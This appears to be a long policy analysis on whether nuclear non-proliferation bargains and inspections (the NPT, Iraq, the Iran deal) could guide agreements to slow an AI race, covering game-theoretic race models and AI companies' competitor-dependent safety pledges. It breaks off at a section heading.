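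The other three nuclear-weapon states later made narrower offers. The stated purpose of the 1985 Soviet agreement was "promoting widespread adherence" to the treaty (IAEA Bulletin, 1988). Some inspections had other origins. As of 2013, the IAEA inspected one of two enrichment plants Russia had supplied to China, because Russia had required inspections in the supply agreement.

Johnson's offer is a clear case of a leading state accepting an outside check to persuade weaker countries to accept a stricter one. But the United States gave up only some convenience and commercial privacy, since the inspectors could not limit its weapons and it could withdraw a site from inspection for military reasons. In return, it made the treaty acceptable to Japan and West Germany, two of the countries most able to build a bomb.

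### A model of a leader and a follower

Stafford and Trager use a mathematical model to ask when a similar bargain could prevent a race in AI. They labelled their 2022 draft preliminary, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) still cited that version.

The model has two states, each with a stock of AI knowledge that grows in steps. The leader starts at least one step ahead. Each period runs as follows:

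1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research has a fixed chance of gaining a step. It also has a fixed chance of causing an accident that harms both states.
3. Each new step beyond what anyone has reached has a fixed chance of producing transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race.
4. If the race continues, the state with more knowledge decides how much of its extra knowledge to share.

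The two states split the benefit of any step they both have, but the leader keeps the full benefit of a step only it has, so it loses something whenever the follower gains a step, even if the follower never wins the race. In every period after the first state reaches transformative AI, that state receives a prize and the other incurs a penalty.

Under the bargain, the follower does no research. Whenever the leader advances a step, it shares one older step with the follower, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader is certain to win, the follower gains knowledge without having to do the research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting. If either breaks the bargain, the sharing ends permanently and they go back to competing.

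### Why payments can fail where sharing works

The leader could offer money instead. A single large payment would not work, because the follower could take it and continue its research. Regular payments run into the commitment problem, because the leader keeps advancing while the follower does not.

Suppose the follower would give up for good if it fell six steps behind. At that point the leader could stop paying. A follower five steps behind can see that the leader's next discovery will end the payments, so it does better to resume its research while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and won't pay at five steps either. The same reasoning applies at four steps, then at three, and so on, so the two would never start the arrangement.

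Sharing technology avoids this because the gap never widens. The follower remains as able to resume the race as it was at the start, so the leader still has a reason to keep its word.

Payments can work when discoveries are rare, because the follower may expect the money to last so long that its eventual end hardly matters. Payments sometimes work where sharing does not. Sharing works better when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off.

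The bargain can also survive imperfect monitoring. In one version of the model, the follower can do research in secret, but it may choose not to because research is expensive and an accident would reveal it. In another version, the follower cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares a step of its progress on a fixed schedule. That arrangement can end through bad luck if the leader goes a while without a discovery and has nothing left to share, because the follower can't tell whether the leader has run out or is cheating.

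### Why the gap can be too small or too large

In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical cases, research succeeds 40 percent of the time, and each new step by the leader has a 10 percent chance of producing transformative AI. If only the leader does research, transformative AI takes 25 periods on average. The winner then gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. Each step of knowledge is worth 0.9 per period, and each state that does research causes an expected 0.25 of accident damage to itself and 0.25 to the other. Both states value each period 5 percent less than the one before.

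| Gap | Leader | Follower | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | Willing to share | Prefers to race | Race |
| 2 steps | Willing to share | Willing to hold back | Bargain |
| 3 steps or more | Prefers not to share | Willing to hold back | Race |

Without a bargain, the follower in this example does research no matter how far behind it is. Gaining a step that the leader already has brings it half of 0.9, or 0.45, in every later period, which is worth 8.55 today. A 40 percent chance of that is worth 3.42, while the follower loses only 1.25 by doing a period of research, including the accident damage to itself.

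Both sides prefer the bargain only when the follower is two steps behind, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. When the follower is one step behind, its chance of winning is too good to give up. When it is three or more steps behind, the leader has too little reason to bargain, because it gains the same 8.55 by keeping one discovery to itself and the follower is unlikely to overtake it.

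Lower stakes do not help the two sides reach a bargain. If the loser's penalty is 1 per period instead of 4, the follower will hold back however large or small the gap, but the leader will not share at any gap because it no longer fears losing enough. If the everyday benefits of AI are small, a follower that is far enough behind drops out without a bargain, and if they are very large, the two sides reach no bargain at any gap.

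We cannot tell from the model whether the American lead over China, roughly seven months by most estimates, is in the middle range. Nobody knows how many steps seven months represents, and the range changes with the assumed benefits and risks.

### How well the treaty fits the model

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear-armed countries could grow greatly within a decade. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, although about 40 are capable of building them. Stafford and Trager interpret this record as an example of the Goldilocks effect: the nuclear-weapon states offered technology because several countries were close to a bomb, and most of the others accepted because they were not too close.

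However, the treaty's effect is hard to separate from that of American pressure. The United States protected its allies with its nuclear weapons and sometimes used that protection as leverage. In 1975 it warned South Korea that buying a French plant for extracting plutonium would put their alliance at risk. South Korea ratified the treaty that year and gave up the plant in 1976.

The studies that Stafford and Trager cite also reach different conclusions about civilian nuclear help. Some find that countries receiving it were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, though one of these also finds that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found in 2020 that the prospect of getting nuclear technology persuaded some countries to join, because most major suppliers began to require membership of non-proliferation agreements after India's 1974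 nuclear test.

India had made the plutonium for that test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India never joined the treaty. North Korea did, but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction* notes that Iran remained a member while enriching uranium almost to weapons grade. In the model, the follower's ability to resume the race gives the leader a reason to keep its promises, but in practice that ability also shortens the time the follower needs for a breakout.

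The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a better match for a race between two states. The United States offered the Soviet Union a share in an international atomic authority if it gave up building its own bomb. The Soviets refused, perhaps because the gap between the two states was too small, but Stalin might have refused whatever the gap. The two superpowers offered the Non-Proliferation Treaty to everyone else, so its success is weak evidence that the United States could make such a bargain with China.

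Ukraine's case shows why the timing of exchanges matters. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had many Soviet warheads on its territory. It sent them to Russia in batches from 1994 to 1996 and received reactor fuel in return. If the fuel had stopped, Ukraine could have stopped the shipments. Russia, the United States and Britain also assured Ukraine that they would respect its borders. When Russia broke that assurance by seizing Crimea in 2014, Ukraine had no warheads left to withhold.

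### The promise to disarm

The model leaves out any limit on the leader's own weapons, the subject of the non-nuclear countries' main complaint about the treaty. The combined American and Soviet stockpile kept growing until 1986, then fell steeply. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) gives a total of 12,241 warheads for all nine nuclear-armed countries in January 2025. Most of the fall came from choices and agreements that the two powers made around the end of the Cold War, and some countries are now adding warheads.

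In the model, the follower answers a broken promise by resuming the race. In practice, non-nuclear countries have mostly just complained. A country that built a bomb in protest would alarm its neighbours and lose its suppliers, and the nuclear-weapon states would still have their own weapons. The non-nuclear countries also gave up a source of leverage in 1995, when the treaty was 25 years old and its members had to decide how long to extend it. They agreed to make it permanent in return for, among other things, a commitment to finish negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests by 1996. Negotiators met that deadline, but the test ban has never entered into force.

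In May 2026 the treaty's members failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row, even though negotiators had dropped a call for the United States and Russia to start talks on a successor to New START. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) attributes the failure to differences over disarmament, while Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) blames a deadlock over Iran. Almost every country is still a member, probably because each benefits from its neighbours' restraint, whatever the nuclear-weapon states do.

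### An IAEA for AI

Many researchers have proposed an AI body modelled on the IAEA. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would pair such a body with a non-proliferation agreement, since the IAEA's inspections rest largely on the NPT. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes giving countries access to AI on condition that they accept monitoring. Mechanisms built into chips would automatically produce logs that serve the same purpose as a reactor's operating records. In 2023 Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify how well countries regulate their own developers.

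Critics object that governments disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, and that software is harder to track than uranium. Inspectors can weigh a fuel rod to check whether material is missing, but stealing a copy of a model leaves the original in place. Monitoring chips avoids part of this problem, though it cannot recover a model that has already leaked. Other critics say that the IAEA has failed. Supporters answer that its safeguards at first covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that it gained wider powers over time.

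Such a body could also divide the world into haves and have-nots, as *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) warns. The paper reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. If so, the United States and China would need to reach some understanding with each other before offering terms to anyone else.

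### What an AI leader could share

Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. With a lead of seven months, the United States would have to share work less than about seven months old, because China could already match anything older. The United States would keep its lead only if China stopped its own advanced research. American companies would also have to give up trade secrets to a foreign competitor and would surely demand compensation.

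The leader could instead let the follower use its models without revealing how they work. This protects more secrets, but the leader can cut off access whenever it likes. A follower that had let its own research lapse would then be as exposed as one that had relied on payments. Access also leaks knowledge, since a follower can train its own models on the answers it receives.

A leader gives up less by sharing safety knowledge than by sharing other AI technology. It could pass on tests for dangerous abilities, accident reports and ways to prevent misuse, and it would benefit if the follower then had fewer accidents. The United States shared basic nuclear safety and security methods with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, when the two were bitter enemies. Complex methods are harder to share because the experts who explain them may reveal secrets. Some AI safety methods also make models more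 useful, so sharing them can help the follower catch up. A follower would also be unlikely to give up a race in exchange for safety advice alone.

Computing power is the closest equivalent to reactor fuel. A supplier can deliver chips in instalments and stop if the follower breaks its commitments, and inspectors can count them. But chips supplied for medical research can also train a forbidden model, and unlike fuel, they are not used up within a few years.

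Other models give further reasons for caution about sharing. In Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025), a technologically advanced country may refuse to share dual-use technology because it fears a later conflict with the recipient. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, a follower uses a risky technology only if it catches up. A leader that tried to reduce the danger by sharing could therefore increase it if it shared enough for the follower to catch up.

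Countries far behind the United States and China might welcome any of these offers, but they cannot threaten either leader. By Stafford and Trager's reasoning, they can therefore expect little from the leaders, unless the leaders fear the accidents those countries might cause.

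## Iraq and Iran: imposed inspections and a negotiated deal

Iraq and Iran both accepted much stricter inspections than the Non-Proliferation Treaty required, under pressure from the United States and its allies, which were far stronger. Iraq had just lost a war and could have expected a lasting embargo or more bombing if it refused. Iran agreed in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. The sanctions hurt, but Iran had endured them for years while its nuclear programme grew, so its inspections count as negotiated, while Iraq's count as imposed.

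### Disarming Iraq

Iraq had belonged to the treaty throughout the 1980s while secretly working on a bomb. After an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in early 1991, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would supervise their destruction, and the IAEA would deal with the nuclear programme. Iraq could not freely sell its oil until it complied.

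Iraq accepted the inspections within three days but then lied about its weapons. According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, Iraq's first declaration listed some chemical weapons and 53 missiles and denied that the country had a biological programme. In June 1991 Iraqis fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from vehicles carrying calutrons, machines that enrich uranium.

The inspectors still found and destroyed many weapons, including about 38,000 chemical munitions, some of them empty. But in the summer of 1991 Iraq also destroyed many weapons in secret. The Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), by the team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, reports that Iraqi leaders ordered all evidence of the biological programme erased, which left Iraq without proof of what it had destroyed. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the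 weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had made biological weapons and hidden missiles, but claimed to have destroyed the missiles in 1991. The inspectors could not confirm this, and they became more suspicious and more intrusive.

### Inspectors and spies

The inspectors relied on foreign governments for experts, aerial photographs and tips. Coe and Vaynman write in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with Iraqis plotting a coup.

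Some of the places the inspectors most needed to see were also the most dangerous for Saddam to show them. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them. The Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes, also protected Saddam himself. Drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman find that almost every blocked visit involved such a site. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the refusals as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

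Iraq also had little to gain from opening up. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the idea that sanctions should end once Iraq had disarmed, and in October 1998 a new law made Saddam's removal official American policy. Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM at the end of that month. It backed down two weeks later under threat of air strikes, but in December UNSCOM reported that Iraq was still obstructing inspections. The inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. The targets included Saddam's security services as well as missile plants. The bombing was meant to enforce inspections, but Iraq responded by keeping inspectors out for almost four years.

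### The inspectors' return and the invasion

In November 2002, facing a likely American invasion, Iraq let inspectors back in with a right to visit every site, including the palaces. American intelligence agencies had already concluded that Iraq was pursuing banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman point out that this conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had previously hidden its programmes so well that analysts did not expect to see direct evidence, so its absence did little to change their minds.

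In less than four months the inspectors made more than 700 visits and found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. But they established that a new missile, the Al Samud II, broke the range limit, and Iraq had begun destroying these missiles when the inspectors withdrew in March 2003. Their head, Hans Blix, had said he needed months more, but the invasion began on 20 March.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

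The Survey Group, which had more than 1,200 members according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Report* (2004), could search where it liked and question captured officials. It concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons the same year. Iraq had continued its biological programme under civilian cover until about 1995, and in 1996 it destroyed the main plant under UN supervision. In the Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD*, Jim Walsh, a security expert at Harvard, says the inspections "worked as well as you would have wanted them to work".

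The group also judged that Saddam meant to rebuild his arsenal once sanctions ended, though probably with a different mix of weapons. It found no written plan and relied mainly on what his subordinates had heard him say or had inferred. Many of these men were in custody and expected to stand trial, so their evidence should be treated with some caution.

In the Survey Group's account, Iraq had not proved its compliance because Saddam had competing aims. He wanted to cooperate enough to get sanctions lifted, but also to keep his scientists' knowledge, limit foreign intrusion and loss of face, and look strong to his enemies. Coe and Vaynman attribute Iraq's refusals to fear for the regime's safety. They reject a common version of the Survey Group's explanation, that Saddam left the world in doubt to deter Iran, citing Koblentz's finding that no evidence supports it and much contradicts it.

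Their explanation fits the later 1990s better than the early years, when Iraq was hiding real equipment and an active biological programme. By the time Iraq had little left to hide, nobody believed it, and it had no records for much of what it had destroyed.

### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman use Iraq to support their general theory that arms control is rare because of the transparency-security trade-off. If it were safe to admit enough inspectors, a state could remove the other side's fear that it will cheat, which is the usual explanation for why arms control is rare.

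In the model, state B may build weapons and state A may respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own. For a deal to work, state A must be likely enough to catch B cheating, but must not learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal.

An example with invented numbers shows how the conditions work. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and a war would leave A with 70 and B with 20 and destroy the other 10. B can spend 1 a year on a secret weapons programme that has a 10 percent chance each year of succeeding, which would raise B's prospects from 20 to 80. Ignoring the discount for later years, a year of cheating brings B an expected gain of 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5. A can offer B at most the 10 that a war would have destroyed in return for restraint. B loses this if A catches it cheating or if the programme succeeds and becomes visible. Cheating is no longer worthwhile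 once the chance of losing the 10 is at least one half, so A must have a 44 percent chance of catching a programme that has not yet succeeded. If the programme has a 15 percent chance of success each year, A needs a 76 percent chance of catching it.

B could also throw out the inspectors and arm openly, which would be worth 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 25 to B. B will therefore reject any deal worth less than 25, so A can keep at most 75. If the inspectors' information raises the value of a war to A from 70 to more than 75, A will prefer to attack, and B will refuse to let the inspectors in.

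When inspection reveals nothing of military use, the second condition no longer applies, and in the model a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman add that without a deal, B keeps inspectors out even though A already knows that B will arm. B does this to avoid giving A an advantage in a conflict, so a refusal need not mean that a state is hiding weapons.

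The theory has been tested on three periods. In the first, Iraq between 1990 and 2003, spying could not establish whether Iraq was cheating, and inspections thorough enough to do so would have endangered Saddam Hussein.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it. Armies and air forces were harder to limit this way, since a factory could switch from airliners to bombers. France insisted on inspection for any such limits. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen, and France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. Yet both countries thought the inspections they had imposed on defeated Germany after the First World War had worked, so imposed inspection does not always leave the stronger side in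 doubt.

In the third period, the Cold War, a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I agreement succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman argue that this was because satellites had improved so much in between. For the INF Treaty, the two sides redesigned the inspections to protect secrets. Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their generals opposed inspectors mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

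The three arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. That makes the cases important, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

### Objections to the theory

Some scholars think states' aims matter more than what inspectors might see. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) argues that governments use arms control to seek advantage as well as disarmament and stability. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state bent on superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, so that ambition alone should not prevent a deal. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) sees the obstacle as the conflict between the United States, which wants to preserve the existing order, and rivals that want to overturn it. On Coe and Vaynman's view, a rival's aims hardly matter if the other side would catch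 any cheating at once. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) holds that we need to know why adversaries would negotiate at all before asking how to enforce an agreement.

Other critics, including the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, say that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had stopped. Coe and Vaynman answer that inspectors could have watched every possible site, and that the Survey Group did something close to this at modest cost. But the Survey Group worked after the regime had fallen, when Iraqi officials were in custody, and even then it could not rule out that fragments of up to 25 biological bombs remained undiscovered. Whether inspections could have satisfied the United States depended on how much doubt its government would tolerate, which was very little after the attacks of September 2001.

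The months before the invasion are also hard for the theory to explain. Iraq had opened its palaces to inspectors, but the invasion went ahead. Perhaps the inspectors needed more time, or perhaps the United States by then wanted Saddam gone whatever they found. In the model, A can always offer B a reward for complying, but the United States had given Iraq good reason to think it would never get one.

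War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* applies the theory to verifying AI agreements, but warns that some arms treaties rested on parity, which might not exist in a race for a lasting monopoly.

### The 2015 deal and the time to a bomb

The Iran deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was between Iran and six powers: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted these main limits:

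| | Before the deal | Limit | Length of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | About 10,000 running, 19,000 installed | 5,060, all of the oldest type | 10 years |
| Stockpile of low-enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Enrichment level | Up to 20 percent | 3.67 percent | 15 years |

Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, while natural uranium contains 0.7 percent. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas. American negotiators based the limits on breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned the deal. They wanted to lengthen it from two or three months to at least a year, so that inspectors would have time to detect a breakout and governments would have time to agree on a response. Turning the uranium into a working weapon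 would take additional time.

A rough calculation shows why the deal limited both centrifuges and uranium. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Producing enough enriched uranium for a bomb takes about 5,000 units from natural uranium, but only about 1,300 from a large stock already at 3.67 percent, because the early stages take most of the work. The 300 kg that Iran could keep, including the fluorine in the gas, held less than a third of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb. Using it would save about 900 units, leaving 4,100. Each of Iran's oldest centrifuges does about 0.9 units a year.

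| Centrifuges | Large stockpile | 300 kg stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.7 months | 5.5 months |
| 5,060 | 3.4 months | 10.8 months |

Either cut alone would have left Iran less than six months from having enough material for a bomb. Official estimates are somewhat longer, probably because they include the time Iran would need to rearrange its centrifuges.

The checks were among the strictest in any arms agreement. Inspectors monitored Iran's enrichment plants, uranium mines and centrifuge workshops, and could seek access to a suspect site through a procedure that took at most 24 days. They did not routinely visit military bases. Coe and Vaynman explain this by their trade-off, since easy access to bases would have given the United States targets for a future war. Vaynman (2017) made a similar point in *Is the U.S. about to ‘cheat’ on the Iran nuclear deal?*, when some Americans wanted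 inspectors to visit all of Iran's military sites.

The negotiators also found a way round the veto, which had divided Baruch and Gromyko in 1946. If any of the six powers complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that resolution to make sure the sanctions returned, but it could not use its veto to stop them.

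### The American withdrawal

The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 anyway and restored American sanctions. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or the armed groups it supported. The deal included no penalty for the United States if it left. Foreign companies that feared losing access to the American market stopped trading with Iran.

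Iran kept to the limits for another year while it pressed European governments to make up for the lost trade. It then abandoned them in steps, exceeding the limits on its stockpile and enrichment level in July 2019. In January 2021 it returned to 20 percent enrichment. It then ended the inspectors' additional rights of access, and in April, days after sabotage at its Natanz plant, it began enriching to 60 percent. Iran described its steps as reversible, and moving gradually gave the other side time to return to the deal. Talks under President Biden came close to restoring the deal but failed.

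In early 2023 a senior Pentagon official, Colin Kahl, put the breakout time at about 12 days. Uranium enriched to 60 percent has had about 99 percent of the enrichment work needed to make it weapons-grade. By 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of it, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

### Strikes and lost inspections

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and nine days later the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors that month because of the danger, and they returned to some undamaged sites in the autumn. Massoud (2025) reports in *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran* that Iran accused the agency of helping the attackers, and that its head, Rafael Grossi, "vigorously" rejected the accusation. UN sanctions returned in September after Britain, France and Germany used the deal's procedure for restoring them, though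 Russia and China disputed the validity of that step.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, and American and Israeli forces hit nuclear sites again. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Indian Defense News' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Presses Iran For Immediate Access To Nuclear Sites* (2026) said the referral would probably achieve little because Russia and China could veto new sanctions. Iran's ambassador told the council that it was criticising the victim and shielding the aggressor.

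In November the agency reported that its inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but had no access to Iran's other nuclear sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel, so visiting it reveals nothing about Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent. The agency did not know how much of that uranium remained or where it was, and it had never seen a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the war began, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

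Grossi proposed that inspectors return gradually. But Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi Rules Out Confirming Iran's Nuclear Programme Is Peaceful Without Inspectors* reported in November that Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, would not admit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's other conditions were met. Grossi had said in October that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the sites.

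Iran now has a strong reason to keep inspectors away, whether or not its charge against the agency is true. If inspectors found the uranium and reported its location, Israel and the United States would learn where to bomb. As with Iraq in 2002, the missing evidence is consistent with either a hidden weapons effort or a government that fears attack.

### Disarmament and assurance

In Iraq, imposed inspection went further towards disarmament than the Iran deal was meant to go. Together with sanctions and the threat of force, it ended the weapons programmes and kept them from restarting. But it did not convince the United States, which went to war partly over weapons that no longer existed.

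The Iran deal left Iran with working centrifuges and the knowledge to build more, but for over three years governments knew fairly precisely how much uranium it had and how long it would need to enrich enough for a bomb. Iran had helped to set the terms, and it received sanctions relief in return for letting inspectors confirm that it was keeping them. Its declarations were also much easier to check than Iraq's, because Iran had large enrichment plants at known sites, whereas Iraq had to account for weapons it had destroyed years before. So part of the difference between the two cases comes from what inspectors had to look for rather than from how each country came to accept inspections.

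The weaker country could not hold the United States to its side of the arrangement in either case. Iraq had no reliable promise that disarming would end the sanctions. Iran had a promise, but when the United States broke it, Iran's only strong response was to enrich more uranium, which made an attack on Iran more likely. Iran had kept the ability to resume its programme, which should have held the United States to the deal according to Stafford and Trager's model. The United States left anyway, perhaps because it believed it could stop Iran with sanctions or bombing and accept the consequences.

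Under the deal, inspectors could account for Iran's uranium stockpile, which was too small for one bomb. The strikes heavily damaged Iran's plants, but at the end of 2026 inspectors could not account for uranium that would be enough for ten bombs. Supporters of the withdrawal can argue that the deal only postponed the problem, since its centrifuge limits would have begun to expire around the end of 2025.

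## Company safety pledges that depend on who is ahead

The leading AI companies publish safety policies that set out how dangerous a model may become before they must add safeguards or stop. These policies aren't outside checks, because a company can rewrite its own policy without the consent of its rivals or a government, and it usually judges its own compliance. But they do show the conditions under which a leader says it would slow down. Since 2023, those conditions have depended increasingly on what competitors do.

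### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for its safety measures, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to. Competitors' behavior had little bearing on these commitments. A footnote ruled out using other companies' already dangerous models as a reason to relax safeguards, since that could start a "race to the bottom". The policy made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

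By May 2025, Anthropic's policy had a footnote saying the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The main text still promised to pause training if security measures were not ready.

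Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from February 2026, replaced the general pledge with promises for particular situations. Two of them require delay:

- Anthropic has built, or will soon build, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
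- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

If a competitor is close behind and careless, neither promise applies.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, kept this wording. Under the policy, a model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI systems doing AI research have roughly doubled the pace of progress. If Anthropic is ahead with a weaker model, it has no duty to delay. It may still choose to pause, as it made explicit in April after readers found the February text unclear (Anthropic, 2026).

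Anthropic says it made the change because the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. That may be true, but every company can make the same argument about the others, and if they all act on it, none of them will stop. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose writer takes significant responsibility for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy. It also accepts that Anthropic was to blame for the impression that it had committed to pausing even if others did not.

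### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version published in April 2025, by default requires the company to have adequate safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and during development if the capability is "Critical". OpenAI may relax these requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when it appeared.

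The two companies therefore treat uncertainty differently. Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it has clear evidence about its competitors, so it may continue if it can't tell how close they are. OpenAI must confirm what a competitor has done before loosening its safeguards. OpenAI's clause also depends on what a competitor has released, not on who is ahead, so it could be used by a company in second place or by a leader whose weaker rival had been reckless.

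Google DeepMind's clause is vaguer. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 said that the company's adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it did not define how much adoption by others would be enough.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. If companies kept such promises, the leader would have less reason to hurry, because its nearest competitor would start helping it. But OpenAI would have to decide whether a competitor met this description, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements.

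| Policy | Condition | Effect | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Models outgrow safety measures | Pause, whatever competitors do | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A significant lead with a highly capable model | Delay while the lead lasts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may relax its own | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
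| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Others do not adopt similar safeguards | It may not adopt its own | Internal councils |
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious project is close to success | Stop competing and assist | OpenAI |

No outsider decides any of these questions. Anthropic comes closest to an exception. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of investors, must both approve if the company justifies going ahead largely by the risks that other companies' systems already pose. For a highly capable model, Anthropic must also get an outside review if the public version of its risk report leaves out important information. The reviewer can publish criticism but cannot stop the model.

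### A race in which safety costs speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the pressure behind these clauses in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's system works safely equals the safety level the team chose, and if the system fails, the disaster affects everyone.

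A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it gives a rival's safe victory depends on its enmity, which ranges from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.25 and the follower 1, each knows both numbers, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 1.25 − 0.8 = 0.45. The follower can beat that score with a safety level just under 0.55. Winning this way is worth almost 0.55 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the follower cuts its safety and wins. If the leader chooses 0.5 instead, the follower would have to go below 0.25 to win, and losing is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The follower gains nothing by undercutting, so 0.5 is the safest level at which the leader can still win, and the chance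 of disaster is 50 percent.

In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Lead | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The lead is measured relative to the capability a team gives up to be completely safe. A three-month lead is therefore long if complete safety sets the team back one month and short if it sets the team back a year. Less enmity helps as much as a longer lead, since halving the enmity has the same effect on how safe the leader can be as halving the capability given up for safety.

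### Why knowing the rival's position can make things worse

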